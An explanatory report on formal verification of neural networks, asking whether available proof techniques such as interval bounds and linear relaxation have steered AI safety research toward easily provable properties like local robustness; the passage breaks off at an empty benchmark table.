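# How available proof techniques shape the definition of AI safety properties

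## What does it mean to prove an AI system safe?

Formal verification is the branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof to establish how a program or machine will behave. Computer scientists developed it for ordinary software from the 1960s onwards, and over the past decade or so have applied it to neural networks, the trained mathematical functions behind most current AI systems. It appeals to people working on AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from such systems, because a proof can cover infinitely many cases, while a test covers only the cases someone tried. Some researchers hope to extend such guarantees to whole AI systems, an approach called guaranteed safe AI.

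Before anyone can prove an AI system safe, someone has to decide which precise statement will stand for "safe". The people who decide usually know beforehand what kinds of statement their methods can handle. This raises the suspicion that formal research on AI safety favours properties that are easy to state and prove over those that matter.

In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) gives the general procedure as describing the system and its requirements mathematically, then using an algorithm to check whether the system meets them. So a proof about an AI system needs a mathematical model of the system, a specification (a formal statement of what the system is required to do or avoid) and an argument that links them. The argument establishes a property, which is a precise statement that is either true or false of the system.

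Bollig also explains why the literature lacks the obvious property, correctness. People want an animal classifier to recognise dogs as dogs, but nobody can define mathematically which pictures show a dog, and anyone who could would probably not need the network. Researchers can specify that small changes to a picture do not change its label, or that a loan decision does not depend on gender. So even before attempting a proof, they have replaced correctness with properties that are easier to state.

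### A complete proof about a small network

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, which computes

ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1)

and answers "A" when this output is positive and "B" otherwise. ReLU is a standard component of neural networks that replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves other numbers alone: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). At the point (0.5, 0.2) the output is 0.3, so the answer is "A". Would the answer still be "A" if each input were off by up to 0.1?

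*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes a specification as a pair of conditions, one on the input and one on the output. The verification problem is to determine whether every input that meets the input condition leads to an output that meets the output condition. Here the input condition is that x1 lies in [0.4, 0.6] and x2 in [0.1, 0.3], and the output condition is that the output is positive.

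The simplest proof technique for such statements is bound propagation, which works layer by layer to compute a range that must contain the network's output for every input in a region. The interval version gives each quantity a lower and an upper bound.

| Quantity | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| x1 − x2 | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 |
| x2 − x1 | 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5 | 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 |
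| ReLU(x1 − x2) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| ReLU(x2 − x1) | 0 | 0 |
| Output | 0.1 − 0 = 0.1 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |

The output lies in [0.1, 0.5] for every point in the box, so it is always positive. This proves "A" for the whole box, including points that are never tested.

Researchers call this property local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input if its output class stays the same for all inputs within a fixed distance of it. Those inputs form a norm ball, whose shape depends on how distance is measured. Here, distance is the largest change in any one coordinate (the L∞ distance), so the ball is a square box. Under ordinary straight-line distance it would be a disc. The table thus proves local robustness at (0.5, 0.2) with radius 0.1. No proof exists for radius 0.2, because the larger box contains the point (0.3, 0.4), where the output is −0.1 and the answer changes to "B".

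Interval bounds can also be too loose. With a plus instead of a minus between the two ReLU terms, the network computes the absolute difference between x1 and x2. For radius 0.2, the interval method then gives an upper bound of 0.8, although the true maximum is 0.7. The bound is too high because the method adds the largest value of each term, and no single input makes both terms positive. Such errors can keep the method from certifying a true property, which makes it incomplete, but they never lead it to certify a false one, so it is still sound.

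The table gives no evidence that "A" is the right answer. The definition that Ren and colleagues use requires only that the network give slightly altered inputs the same label it gives the reference input. If the right answer at (0.5, 0.2) is "B", the table proves that the network is consistently wrong. Similarly, a classifier that mistakes a lorry for a cloud satisfies the definition as long as it makes the same mistake about every slightly altered picture of the lorry.

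### Three gaps

Smith (1985) argued in *The Limits of Correctness* that computer scientists should stop using the phrase "proof of correctness". Such a proof shows that a program is compatible with a specification, which is a formal object of much the same kind. Smith wanted to call this "relative consistency", and a program that has it can still go wrong.

The specification gap is the difference between what a specification says and what people wanted from the system. Smith gives the example of a factoring program that, given a number C, must produce A and B such that A × B = C. Someone proves that the program meets this specification, types in 14, and gets back 1 and 14. Excluding 1 does not fix the specification, because −1 and −14 also satisfy it. Smith doubted that anyone could ever write everything down, and imagined a refrigerator contract that specifies temperature, power use, cost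 and volume but does not forbid the refrigerator from throwing objects at whoever opens the door.

Real proofs have run into the same trouble. *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice*, from the newsletter Computer Things, discusses verified programs for "leftpad", the task of padding a piece of text to a given length. Most of them reportedly add too few dashes in front of a Hebrew letter that carries several marks. The proofs are valid, but the people who wrote them use "correct" to mean "meets the specification", while most people take it to mean "free of bugs". Smith did grant that trying to construct a proof is useful, because it forces people to spell out their assumptions and reveals many bugs along the way.

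A proof also depends on how well its model matches the world. Suppose x1 and x2 in the small network are sensor readings. The box of radius 0.1 then represents the assumption that neither sensor is ever off by more than 0.1. If one of them jams at zero, the input falls outside the box and the proof no longer applies. Smith gives a more alarming case. In October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack because its radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon. Officers judged an attack unlikely, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. The designers had not thought of the moon, so a proof that the software met their specification would not have covered it either.

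These two gaps interact, as a well-known case from aviation shows. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In an early prototype, 45 small neural networks replaced a lookup table a thousand times their size, and these networks became a popular benchmark for verification tools. Most of that work checks properties of a single run of a single network, such as that the system commands a turn if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the aircraft do not collide, which is the purpose of the system.

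To state that requirement, Bak and Tran needed a world model, a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings. Their model assumes perfect sensors, instant compliance with every command, and another aircraft that flies in a straight line at constant speed. Even under these assumptions, the attempt at a proof turned up near mid-air collisions, usually within a minute, and the collisions recurred when they replayed them on the original networks. In one, the aircraft is already moving clear when the system turns it back into the other's path. Some of these cases would have been hard to find by random testing. For encounters in which the two aircraft start at different heights and converge, 1.5 million simulated flights produced an average of 0.07 collisions.

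Every assumption favours the system, so the failures are hard to blame on the assumptions. A proof of safety under the same assumptions would have been much weaker evidence, because real pilots manoeuvre and real sensors err. Bak and Tran narrowed the specification gap, but they relied on unrealistic assumptions about the world to do it.

They did obtain a proof for fast aircraft, flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but it holds for a version of the system that first rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid. This illustrates the remaining gap, between the system in the proof and the program that runs. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) identifies the same gap in neural-network verification generally. Verifiers treat a network as a function on the real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so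 rounding makes the result depend on the order of operations. In standard double precision, rounding down, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 comes to 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 comes to 1. Parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next.

Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier can be sound for the real-number network and still give bounds that the deployed network violates. All the verifiers they tested failed in this way on networks designed to expose the difference. More exact arithmetic inside the verifier does not help, because it only describes the real-number network more exactly. How much this matters depends on the network. In the small example above, the output stays at least 0.1 away from zero and rounding errors are around a million billion times smaller, so the difference is harmless.

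Working with an idealised object is often a deliberate choice. Leslie Lamport, whose work on concurrent programs shaped much of formal verification, recalls in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024) caring about algorithms, not programs. Lamport adds that most algorithms are described with an infinite set of possible states because a finite set would add distracting complications. The infinite version is less realistic but easier to reason about.

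### "Safe" and "safety property"

The word "safe" also causes confusion. In everyday use, a safe system is one that does not hurt people. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, uses the word this way in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, and she traces virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements. If she is right, most of the danger lies in the specification gap.

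In formal verification, "safety" has a different meaning. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) divided the properties one might prove about a program into two types. A safety property states that something will not happen, for example that a program never puts a message into a full buffer. A liveness property states that something must happen, for example that the program eventually finishes.

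Alpern and Schneider (1985) formalized the distinction between safety and liveness in *Defining Liveness*. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of acceptable executions. A set P is a safety property if every execution outside P begins with a finite sequence of states that cannot be continued into an execution in P. A violation therefore occurs at an identifiable moment, and nothing later can repair it. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states can be continued into an execution in P. They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

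A safety property in the technical sense need not involve harm. "The program never prints the letter q" is a safety property. An emergency line that never sends an ambulance is plainly unsafe in the everyday sense, yet the requirement it breaks, "every call eventually gets an ambulance", is a liveness property, because at any given moment the ambulance might still come. Adding a ten-minute deadline turns the requirement into a safety property. The technical class is therefore wider than it first looks, but someone has to choose the deadline.

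Alpern and Schneider distinguish safety properties from liveness properties because people prove them by different techniques. To prove a safety property, one looks for an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves. In Lamport's buffer example, the invariant is that the number of messages stays between zero and the buffer's capacity. To prove a liveness property, one typically looks for a quantity that shrinks as the program runs and cannot shrink forever. Lamport published proof methods for both classes in 1977, before the rigorous definitions appeared in 1984 and 1985.

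This looks like a technique shaping a definition, but intuition shaped it too. Alpern and Schneider tried stricter definitions of liveness and rejected them because they excluded cases that intuitively belong, such as the guarantee that every request eventually gets service. They also thought it naive to hope for a proof that a definition of safety or liveness is correct, since "good things" and "bad things" are not well-defined.

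### Properties that need more than one run

Some requirements do not fit this scheme because no single execution can violate them. Suppose a bank's network must treat two applicants alike if they differ only in gender. Showing a violation requires two such applicants, one whom the network accepts and one whom it refuses. *CertiFair* (2022) contrasts this with local robustness, where a single input is enough to show a violation. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) explains that one input is enough because local robustness has a fixed reference point whose class is already known.

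A property that can be judged only by comparing several executions of a system is a hyperproperty, a term introduced in *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009). An ordinary property is a set of acceptable executions, and a system has the property if all its executions belong to the set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of executions, where each set is in effect the complete behavior of one acceptable system.

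Verifiers built for single runs can sometimes handle hyperproperties. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) places two copies of a network side by side and feeds both applicants in as one long input. A comparison between two runs of the original network then becomes a property of single runs of the combined network. Methods for checking some hyperproperties existed before the term did, and Clarkson and Schneider's verification method generalises earlier work on secure information flow. They defined hyperproperties to capture security policies that ordinary properties could not express, such as the rule that secret inputs must not affect what the public can observe, but they conceded when they published the definition that they had no complete method for verifying everything it covered.

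Fred Schneider co-wrote both the 1985 and 2009 papers, so he has worked in both directions. Researchers can start with a concern, look for a definition that captures it, and then look for a proof, which they may never find. Or they can start with a proof technique, such as interval bounds, and define the property as something the technique can establish. A proof is then likely, but it may be of something nobody needed. Formal AI safety research has to be judged by which order produced its definitions and, where the technique came first, by whether the definitions turned out to be useful anyway.

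## How would one recognise a streetlight effect in definitions?

The streetlight effect is the habit of searching where searching is easy instead of where the answer is likely to be. The name comes from an old joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a street lamp, because he can see there. Researchers are suspected of the same habit when they seem to prove what they can and neglect what matters. Almost any field will appear to show the effect, since every field has methods that work better on some problems than on others. To test the suspicion, one has to know what a field would look like without the effect.

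### Gems and genes

In *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) studied the effect in settings where they could tell what the searchers had missed. In their model, several people choose among projects worth a low, medium or high amount. The people know how common each value is, but a particular project's value is unknown until someone tries it. They choose in two rounds, and everyone sees the results of the first before the second. Any number of people can pick the same project, and each earns its full value.

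Information does harm for some project values. Suppose five people face five projects, each worth 0 with probability 0.7, 6 with probability 0.1 and 15 with probability 0.2. With no information, they spread out and try all five, so each expects 0.1 × 6 + 0.2 × 15 = 3.6 in the first round. In the second round, everyone takes the best of the five. The chance that at least one project is worth 15 is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, and the best project is worth 11.0 on average, so each person expects a total of 14.6 over the two rounds.

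Now suppose someone reveals at the start that a particular project is worth 6. Taking it twice brings in 12. A person who explores alone expects 3.6 in the first round and 7.8 in the second (15 with probability 0.2, otherwise 6 from the known project), a total of 11.4, so nobody explores. Everyone gets 12, which is less than they could have expected without this information, and the chance of finding a project worth 15 drops from 67% to zero.

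If four people explored the four unknown projects while the fifth took the known one, the group would average 15.4. But each of the four does better by leaving the exploring to others, so the group can fall into the trap without anyone being lazy or mistaken. The trap also arises only when the revealed project is good enough to settle for. If it is worth 0, people avoid it and search the rest much as before.

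Hoelzemann and colleagues then ran a preregistered online experiment with 180 participants from a pool in Vienna. In groups of five, participants searched five mountains for hidden gems. Each mountain held a topaz with probability 60%, a ruby with probability 20% or a diamond with probability 20%, worth, for example, 1, 6 and 11 respectively. The rules followed the model, and part of each participant's pay depended on the gems they found in one randomly chosen round. In some rounds, participants saw one gem at the start. Compared with seeing nothing, seeing a ruby lowered group earnings by about 5%. It also lowered the share of hidden mountains that groups explored by 38.6 percentage points and their chance of finding a diamond, in rounds that had one, by 56%. Seeing a topaz made no significant difference. Competition weakened the effect of seeing a ruby. When at most three people could be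 paid for the same mountain, seeing a ruby still reduced exploration but no longer reduced earnings, and when only one person could be paid, it had no significant effect.

The same team tested whether scientists behave like this by studying the search for genes that cause diseases. More than 19,000 human genes code for proteins, and a researcher can either follow up a gene that already looks promising or try a new one. The team used a database that scores each link between a gene and a disease by the strength of the evidence. They counted the top 10% of links as breakthroughs and the next 30% as medium finds, and sorted diseases by the best gene researchers had found by 2000. When that gene was a medium find, a later breakthrough was 16 percentage points less likely than when all the early candidates were weak.

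Research on two diseases shows how this can happen. In 1982 a study found a moderate link between Tangier disease, which leaves people with very little HDL cholesterol, and a gene called APOA1. Researchers focused on that gene and identified the real cause, ABCA1, only in 1999. Gardner syndrome, a genetic disorder of the colon, had a similar number of publications, but early work on it found no comparable lead. Researchers searched more widely and had identified the responsible gene by 1991.

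The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In their June 2025 revision, Hoelzemann and colleagues give 16 points in the abstract and conclusion but 11 in the section on the main comparison, and they put the average delay at 2.8 years in one place and 1.7 in another. Diseases with a medium gene might also be harder cases. To address this, Hoelzemann and colleagues used the fact that a human gene is cheaper to study if laboratory mice have a counterpart, so researchers reach such genes 2.6 years earlier on average. For some diseases, an unusually large share of these convenient genes are medium ones, for reasons that should have little to do with how hard the disease is. Breakthroughs were also less likely and slower for those diseases. A lack of better genes to find does not seem to explain the delay. Among diseases for which researchers had found a high-value gene by 2019,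 those with an early medium find still took longer, although they had seen as much exploration as the others over the whole period.

All of this concerns data about projects, so applying it to proof techniques is an analogy. The mouse genes come closest, because there a convenient tool determines where people look first. The analogy is looser elsewhere. Everyone in the experiment could see that a ruby is worth less than a diamond, whereas researchers disagree about what a given safety property is worth. The ruby's value was also fixed, while a modest theorem may lead to a better one. In genetics, medium genes for one disease seldom turned out to be breakthroughs for a related disease, but definitions may behave differently.

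Still, the analogy suggests that a moderately useful property on which many people can make steady progress would do more damage than a worthless one, which people would abandon. The effect in genetics was also strong in diseases that few scientists studied and undetectable in the most heavily studied ones, so a small field may be more susceptible to it.

### When a proof should shape a definition

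Proof techniques often shape definitions in mathematics, and this is not in itself a fault. Lakatos, the philosopher who did most to explain why, also shared the worry about a streetlight effect. *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963) opens by observing that when a powerful new method appears, the problems it can handle advance quickly and attract attention, while people ignore or even despise the rest. Lakatos thought the philosophy of mathematics had confined itself to fully formalised theories because the new methods of logic worked on those. He compared this to an early anatomist so taken with dissection that he equates biology with the study of dead bodies.

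His main example is a theorem about polyhedra, solids with flat faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. In an imaginary classroom, pupils conjecture that V − E + F = 2 for every polyhedron, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. Their teacher offers a proof that goes back to the French mathematician Cauchy.

1. Imagine that the polyhedron is hollow and made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. Only a face has gone, so it remains to show that V − E + F = 1 for the flat network.
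2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so V − E + F stays the same.
3. Remove the triangles one by one from the outside, in a suitable order. Each time, either one edge and one face disappear, or two edges, one corner and one face. Again V − E + F stays the same. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

Then the pupils find counterexamples. A cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4. A picture frame with mitred corners has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0.

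One pupil insists that these are not real polyhedra and writes a new definition to exclude each one. Lakatos called this monster-barring. Another pupil asks sarcastically why they do not just define a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2, which would save the theorem by making it trivially true.

Lakatos's book version, *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), describes a better response, which is to find the step of the proof that the counterexample breaks and make that step a condition of the theorem. For the picture frame, this is the first step, because the frame can't be stretched flat after one face is removed. The improved theorem covers the polyhedra that can be flattened this way. Lakatos called a concept proof-generated when mathematicians adopt its definition because it makes the proof work.

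This differs from the sarcastic proposal because one can find out whether a solid flattens without counting anything, so people still learn something from the theorem that they did not put into the definition. The resulting class also turned out to be natural. According to *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009), the polyhedra that satisfy the formula are those that are topologically spheres, meaning one could deform them into a sphere without tearing or gluing.

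### Other reasons for a definition

Werndl (2009), in *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics*, thought this account important but incomplete. She examined the main definitions of randomness in ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of systems that change over time, and found that only one was proof-generated. Mathematicians defended the others in three other ways.

A definition has a natural-world justification if it captures an idea that is valuable for describing or understanding something outside the mathematics. Several definitions may capture the same vague idea, so there need not be a single best one. A definition has a condition-justification if it is equivalent, in a natural way, to a condition that mathematicians already value. Redundancy-justification is more modest and requires only that the new definition drop a requirement that follows from the others.

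The history of one of these definitions shows how hard it can be to tell a retreat from an advance. In 1932 the mathematician Eberhard Hopf started from the observation that dye in a fluid eventually spreads evenly. He expressed this as strong mixing. If A is the region where the dye starts, TⁿA the region it occupies after n steps, and μ measures a region's share of the whole, then for every region B

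μ(TⁿA ∩ B) → μ(A)μ(B) as n grows.

If dye is stirred into a fluid, strong mixing means that any given region's share of the dye approaches its share of the volume. Hopf conjectured that strong mixing was equivalent to another condition that interested him, but he could not prove it, and the conjecture was later shown to be false. He instead looked for a weaker property that was equivalent and arrived at weak mixing, which allows exceptions at a vanishing proportion of times. John von Neumann noted in the same year that weak mixing has a natural meaning: any event is approximately independent of almost every event far enough in the past. Without that justification, Hopf would seem to have given up what he wanted for what he could prove. The justification became more important when research on chaos expanded rapidly in the 1960s.

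Werndl criticises Lakatos for missing both the variety of good reasons for a definition and the way they combine. For example, mathematicians needed Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, the one proof-generated definition in her study, to prove that certain systems with the same spectrum are different, but it also measures the greatest average amount of information that a system can produce per step. We therefore cannot tell from a definition's use in a proof whether it also has other uses.

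Werndl also warns against reading a meaning into a definition that it does not have. The philosophers Batterman and Sklar thought that one definition of a Bernoulli system, a system equivalent to repeated throws of a die, expressed an intuitive idea of randomness. Werndl found no intuitive reason for part of that definition, which was included to make the whole equivalent to an earlier definition. Readers of formal work on AI can easily make the same mistake with names such as "robust", "fair" and "safety property".

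In pure mathematics, a definition doesn't need a justification from the natural world. Mathematicians adopted uniform convergence, a condition on sequences of functions, because they needed it to prove that a limit of continuous functions is continuous. (Ordinary convergence is not enough. The functions x, x², x³ and so on are all continuous from 0 to 1, but their limit is 0 everywhere except at 1, where it jumps to 1.) Werndl agrees with Lakatos that such a definition is reasonable if the theorem is valuable. But hardly anyone wants a theorem about a particular neural network for its own sake. People want it because of what the network might do to a passenger or a patient, so at least one step in the justification of a safety definition has to come from outside the mathematics.

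### The complaint about alignment research

In December 2024, John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people want), accused his own field of a streetlight effect. He claimed that most alignment researchers choose easy problems over ones that might decide whether humanity survives. He took this as given and tried to explain why it happens.

Wentworth's main explanation is selection. A hypothetical researcher, Alice, works on getting an AI system to reveal what it knows, realises after a few months that she is making no progress, and moves to another topic. Another, Bob, works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He gets some small results, so he continues and his funders keep paying. When this happens across a field, most of the people left are working on tractable problems, even if nobody chose a problem because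 it was easy. Wentworth admits that on this model the easy problems might be the right ones. He also offers a psychological explanation: newcomers notice a hard problem, see no way to approach it, turn to something else, and only then find a reason for doing so.

Wentworth applies the streetlight criticism mainly to work on making current kinds of AI system safer, including debate, rather than to formal research. He is less critical of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, although he thinks most of it is poor. The people he saw making progress on the hard problems were the sort who attend a particular theory conference, many of them physicists, though he did not think that only theorists could do it. He has argued elsewhere for seeking out the "True Names" of concepts, and he seems to regard much mathematical work as a way to avoid the streetlight effect.

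One critic from outside the field, who did not fully endorse the argument, turned the accusation back on the theorists. The critic argued that they are the ones searching under the streetlight, because their toy models omit the awkward details of real systems and make claims about the world look more rigorous than they are. Another critic complained that agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents and their goals are, sometimes assumed unlimited computing power or a sharp boundary between an agent and its surroundings. A defender replied that every technical field studies what its models do in the limit, and that people in agent foundations had spent years pointing out that the boundary is unrealistic.

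A more basic difficulty, which several people raised in reply, is that theorists disagree about which parts of alignment are hard. Their lists differ, so most must be at least partly wrong, and someone who works on a hard problem for years may be working on an irrelevant one. Wentworth also gives little evidence for so large a claim. Alice and Bob are invented, and he doesn't count how many people work on which problems. However, his selection mechanism is plausible, and it would affect people who prove theorems as readily as people who run experiments.

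### The case for simple problems

An alternative explanation is that researchers sensibly start with a simplified problem because they can solve it and the solution may help with the real one. Lamport described algorithms with infinitely many states for this kind of reason, and defenders of theorems about power-seeking AI make a similar argument. Starting with the simplified problem may even be right, since researchers will find a useful answer if there is one to find there, and they might find none by working on the real problem directly.

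One reply to Wentworth cited the history of language models. For years many specialists dismissed them as shallow imitation that missed the essence of language, and scaling them up seemed uninteresting, but that turned out to be how the field advanced. The example is a good reason not to judge a line of research by how superficial it looks early on. It does not show that alignment research will go the same way, because developers could see language models improving, whereas a safety property can become easier to prove without anybody becoming safer.

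Deliberate simplification and a streetlight effect look similar at any one moment, since both predict a lot of work on tractable properties, but they predict different work over time. If researchers simplified on purpose, we would expect them to put back what they left out as soon as they can, or at least keep track of what is missing. Under a streetlight effect, they would keep refining results about the simplified property and mention the original concern mainly in introductions.

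### Five tests

These arguments suggest five questions to ask about any formal safety property.

1. Did the concern precede the technique? Dates and stated motives can often settle this, but a "no" is only grounds for suspicion. Werndl separates the way someone arrives at a definition from the reasons for keeping it, and notes that even a definition which a computer produced at random could turn out to capture an important idea.

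2. Does the definition change when the tool changes? If people want a property for its own sake, a better tool should first of all bring more proofs of the same property. If each new tool brings a property shaped to fit it, the tool is probably in charge. The direction of change matters, though. A definition that moves closer to the original concern as tools improve is what the sensible-simplification view predicts.

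3. Is there a natural-world justification? It has to cover the whole definition, including whatever distance, threshold or assumption makes the proof go through. Otherwise it fails as the intuitive reading of Bernoulli systems did. Silence proves little here. Werndl found that mathematicians usually only hint at their reasons for a definition, and that many textbooks give none, so one has to ask whether a good reason exists as well as whether anyone printed it.

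4. Does success on the property carry over to the original concern? This is partly an empirical question, and it counts for more than where the definition came from. A property invented to suit a tool is welcome if systems that have it turn out to hurt fewer people. The near-collisions that Bak and Tran found in ACAS Xu, a popular verification benchmark, show why one has to check.

5. Does the work crowd out alternatives? This is the harm that Hoelzemann and colleagues measured, and it can occur even when a property is useful and everyone who works on it is acting reasonably. It is also the hardest thing to establish. They could compare thousands of diseases, some with a tempting early result and some without, while formal AI safety has only one history. The available evidence is more indirect: which properties appear in benchmarks and competitions, whether researchers drop a concern after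 stating it, and whether those who pursue a harder property find tools and colleagues to help them.

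## Why do neural-network verifiers mostly check local robustness?

A neural-network verifier is a program that tries either to prove a property of a network or to find an input that violates it. Most research on verifiers concerns local robustness. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) complain in *The CAISAR Platform* that verifiers keep getting better at checking it but still cannot check many other properties. The focus on local robustness is partly due to how verifiers calculate.

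### Tightening a bound

The interval method takes little compute, but its bounds are loose. For the network ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) and radius 0.2, it gave an upper bound of 0.8, while the true maximum was 0.7. Such errors grow quickly in deep networks. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) used intervals in place of a better method at some inner points of a network, and one bound moved by 792.

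The better method is linear relaxation, which encloses each ReLU between straight lines. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

Below the graph, any line λz with λ between 0 and 1 will do. In the example, write d for x1 − x2, which lies between −0.1 and 0.7. Then

ReLU(d) ≤ 0.875(d + 0.1) and ReLU(−d) ≤ 0.125(0.7 − d),

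so the output is at most 0.75d + 0.175. Since d is at most 0.7, the output is at most 0.7, which is exact. The interval method treats the two ReLUs as unrelated, while the lines keep track of the d they share.

Branch-and-bound removes the same error by splitting the problem into cases. If d is at least 0, the second ReLU is zero and the output is d, which is at most 0.7. If d is negative, the first ReLU is zero and the output is −d, which is at most 0.1. Both ReLUs are linear within each case, so the verifier doesn't need to approximate them.

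For larger networks, verifiers combine the two. They compute a bound by relaxation, split on a ReLU if the bound does not prove the requirement, and continue until they have proved every case or found a real violation. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which a network's output must never fall below −2.5. The first bound falls short by 2.1, but the input it suggests as a violation does not actually violate the requirement. Two rounds of splitting produce four cases. The verifier proves two, leaves one undecided, and finds a real violation in the last, which shows that the network does not meet the requirement.

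Splitting can be slow, because k undecided ReLUs can produce up to 2ᵏ cases. Verifying the robustness of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. One researcher ran a leading verifier on 60,000 robustness problems for image classifiers, and 2,994 remained unresolved after 1,000 seconds each, even though the classifiers had been trained with the aim of making their robustness certifiable.

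### Why the box is small

Relaxation ends with a linear bound a·x + b on the output. Over a box with centre c and radius ε, the lowest value of this bound is

a·c + b − ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|),

which a computer can work out in one pass through the coefficients, even for a picture with 150,000 of them. An irregular region, such as the set of all pictures of dogs, has no such formula.

A linear condition on the outputs is equally convenient. A classifier ranks "dog" above "cat" when the dog score minus the cat score is positive. Subtraction is linear, so Szász and colleagues treat it as one more layer of the network, and the verifier only has to show that the new outputs are never negative.

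A small box also makes verification easier. With radius 0.1 in the example, d lay between 0.1 and 0.5, so the sign of each ReLU's input was known and even the interval bounds were exact. With radius 0.2, the sign became uncertain and the errors appeared. In a large network, a wider box usually leaves more ReLUs undecided, which means looser lines and more cases. The ReluSplitter benchmark makes a property harder to prove by rewriting the network to compute the same function with more undecided ReLUs.

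Local robustness suits these methods because it involves only a small box around a known input and a comparison between scores. That doesn't mean the methods created the interest in it. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) recall in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that verification began with networks that control vehicles and only later spread to robustness. Researchers were worried because changes too small to see can alter what an image classifier reports, and a car's vision system might miss a pedestrian.

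### The language of the questions

People usually put their questions to verifiers in a language called VNN-LIB, the standard format of VNN-COMP, a competition between verifiers that has taken place every year since 2020. Alberti and colleagues give the general form of a VNN-LIB specification, which in slightly simpler notation is:

for every input x with aᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ bᵢ for all i, the output y = f(x) satisfies cⱼ ≤ yⱼ ≤ dⱼ for all j, and yₚ ≤ yₖ for all k in K.

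Here a, b, c and d are lists of fixed numbers, and K is a set of outputs that must be at least as large as output p. (Competition files can also join several such conditions with "or".) The file itself describes a violation, so the core of a specification for the first example in this report, where the output had to be positive, looks like this:

```
(assert (and (<= 0.4 X0) (<= X0 0.6)))
(assert (and (<= 0.1 X1) (<= X1 0.3)))
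(assert (<= Y0 0.0))
```

If no input satisfies all three lines, the property holds.

Alberti and colleagues attribute VNN-LIB's limits to its original purpose of serving a community focused on local robustness. It can't express hyperproperties or properties of several networks at once. It also doesn't cover processing outside the network. Software often rescales an input before the network receives it, and a specification that leaves this out may apply to different inputs than its author intended. Cordeiro and colleagues add that a VNN-LIB specification can't refer to a network's inner neurons or to a data set. They also complain that a definition of robustness that fits on one line of mathematics takes a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB for a network with 792 inputs.

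People who wanted to check other properties have often changed the network to fit the specification language. Two benchmarks described in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, do this while keeping the original property. The designers of LinearizeNN needed an output condition that depended on the input, so they added a connection that copies the input to the output. A benchmark on power grids involves sines and cosines, which the specification language lacks, so its designers built the calculation into the network.

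NN4Sys is a benchmark for verifying neural networks inside computer systems such as databases. One of these systems uses a tree of small networks, where the output of the first determines which of the others is used. Verifiers couldn't easily handle this selection step, so NN4Sys replaces the tree with a single larger network. A proof about that network doesn't show that the original tree has the same property.

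*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), a new version of the language, removes several of these obstacles. A query can now declare several networks, state that two of them are identical, and refer to values at inner layers. Users can compare two copies of a network to ask directly whether it is monotonic, meaning that a larger input never produces a smaller output. The new version also has a precise mathematical meaning, formalised in the proof assistant Agda.

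A query still tests only whether some inputs satisfy all its conditions, so it cannot express a requirement that combines "for every" and "there is", such as "for every position of the obstacle there is a steering angle that avoids it". The grammar also has no way to refer to a data set. And a verifier can support the new version without handling queries about more than one network, so it may not be able to check every query that the grammar allows.

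### What the competition asks

Cordeiro and colleagues divide the properties that people verify into three categories. Geometric properties, such as local robustness, concern the region around a data point and don't depend on what the data mean. Hyperproperties, in their usage, require guarantees for any input, not only those near the data. Domain-specific properties depend on what the inputs and outputs represent, such as distances and speeds.

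Ladner and colleagues list 30 benchmarks for 2026, containing 3,618 instances, each consisting of one property of one network and a time limit. The table below classifies the 23 benchmarks that have descriptions by property. A benchmark counts as local robustness if it requires the network's answer to stay stable throughout a region around one reference input, even if the region represents a camera movement or a reworded sentence. A benchmark with several kinds of property counts as mixed. Seven benchmarks have no description. The names of two of these, "isomorphic" and "monotonic" ACAS Xu, suggest comparisons between networks or runs, and the other five remain unclassified.

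| Type of property | Benchmarks | Instances |
|---|---|---|
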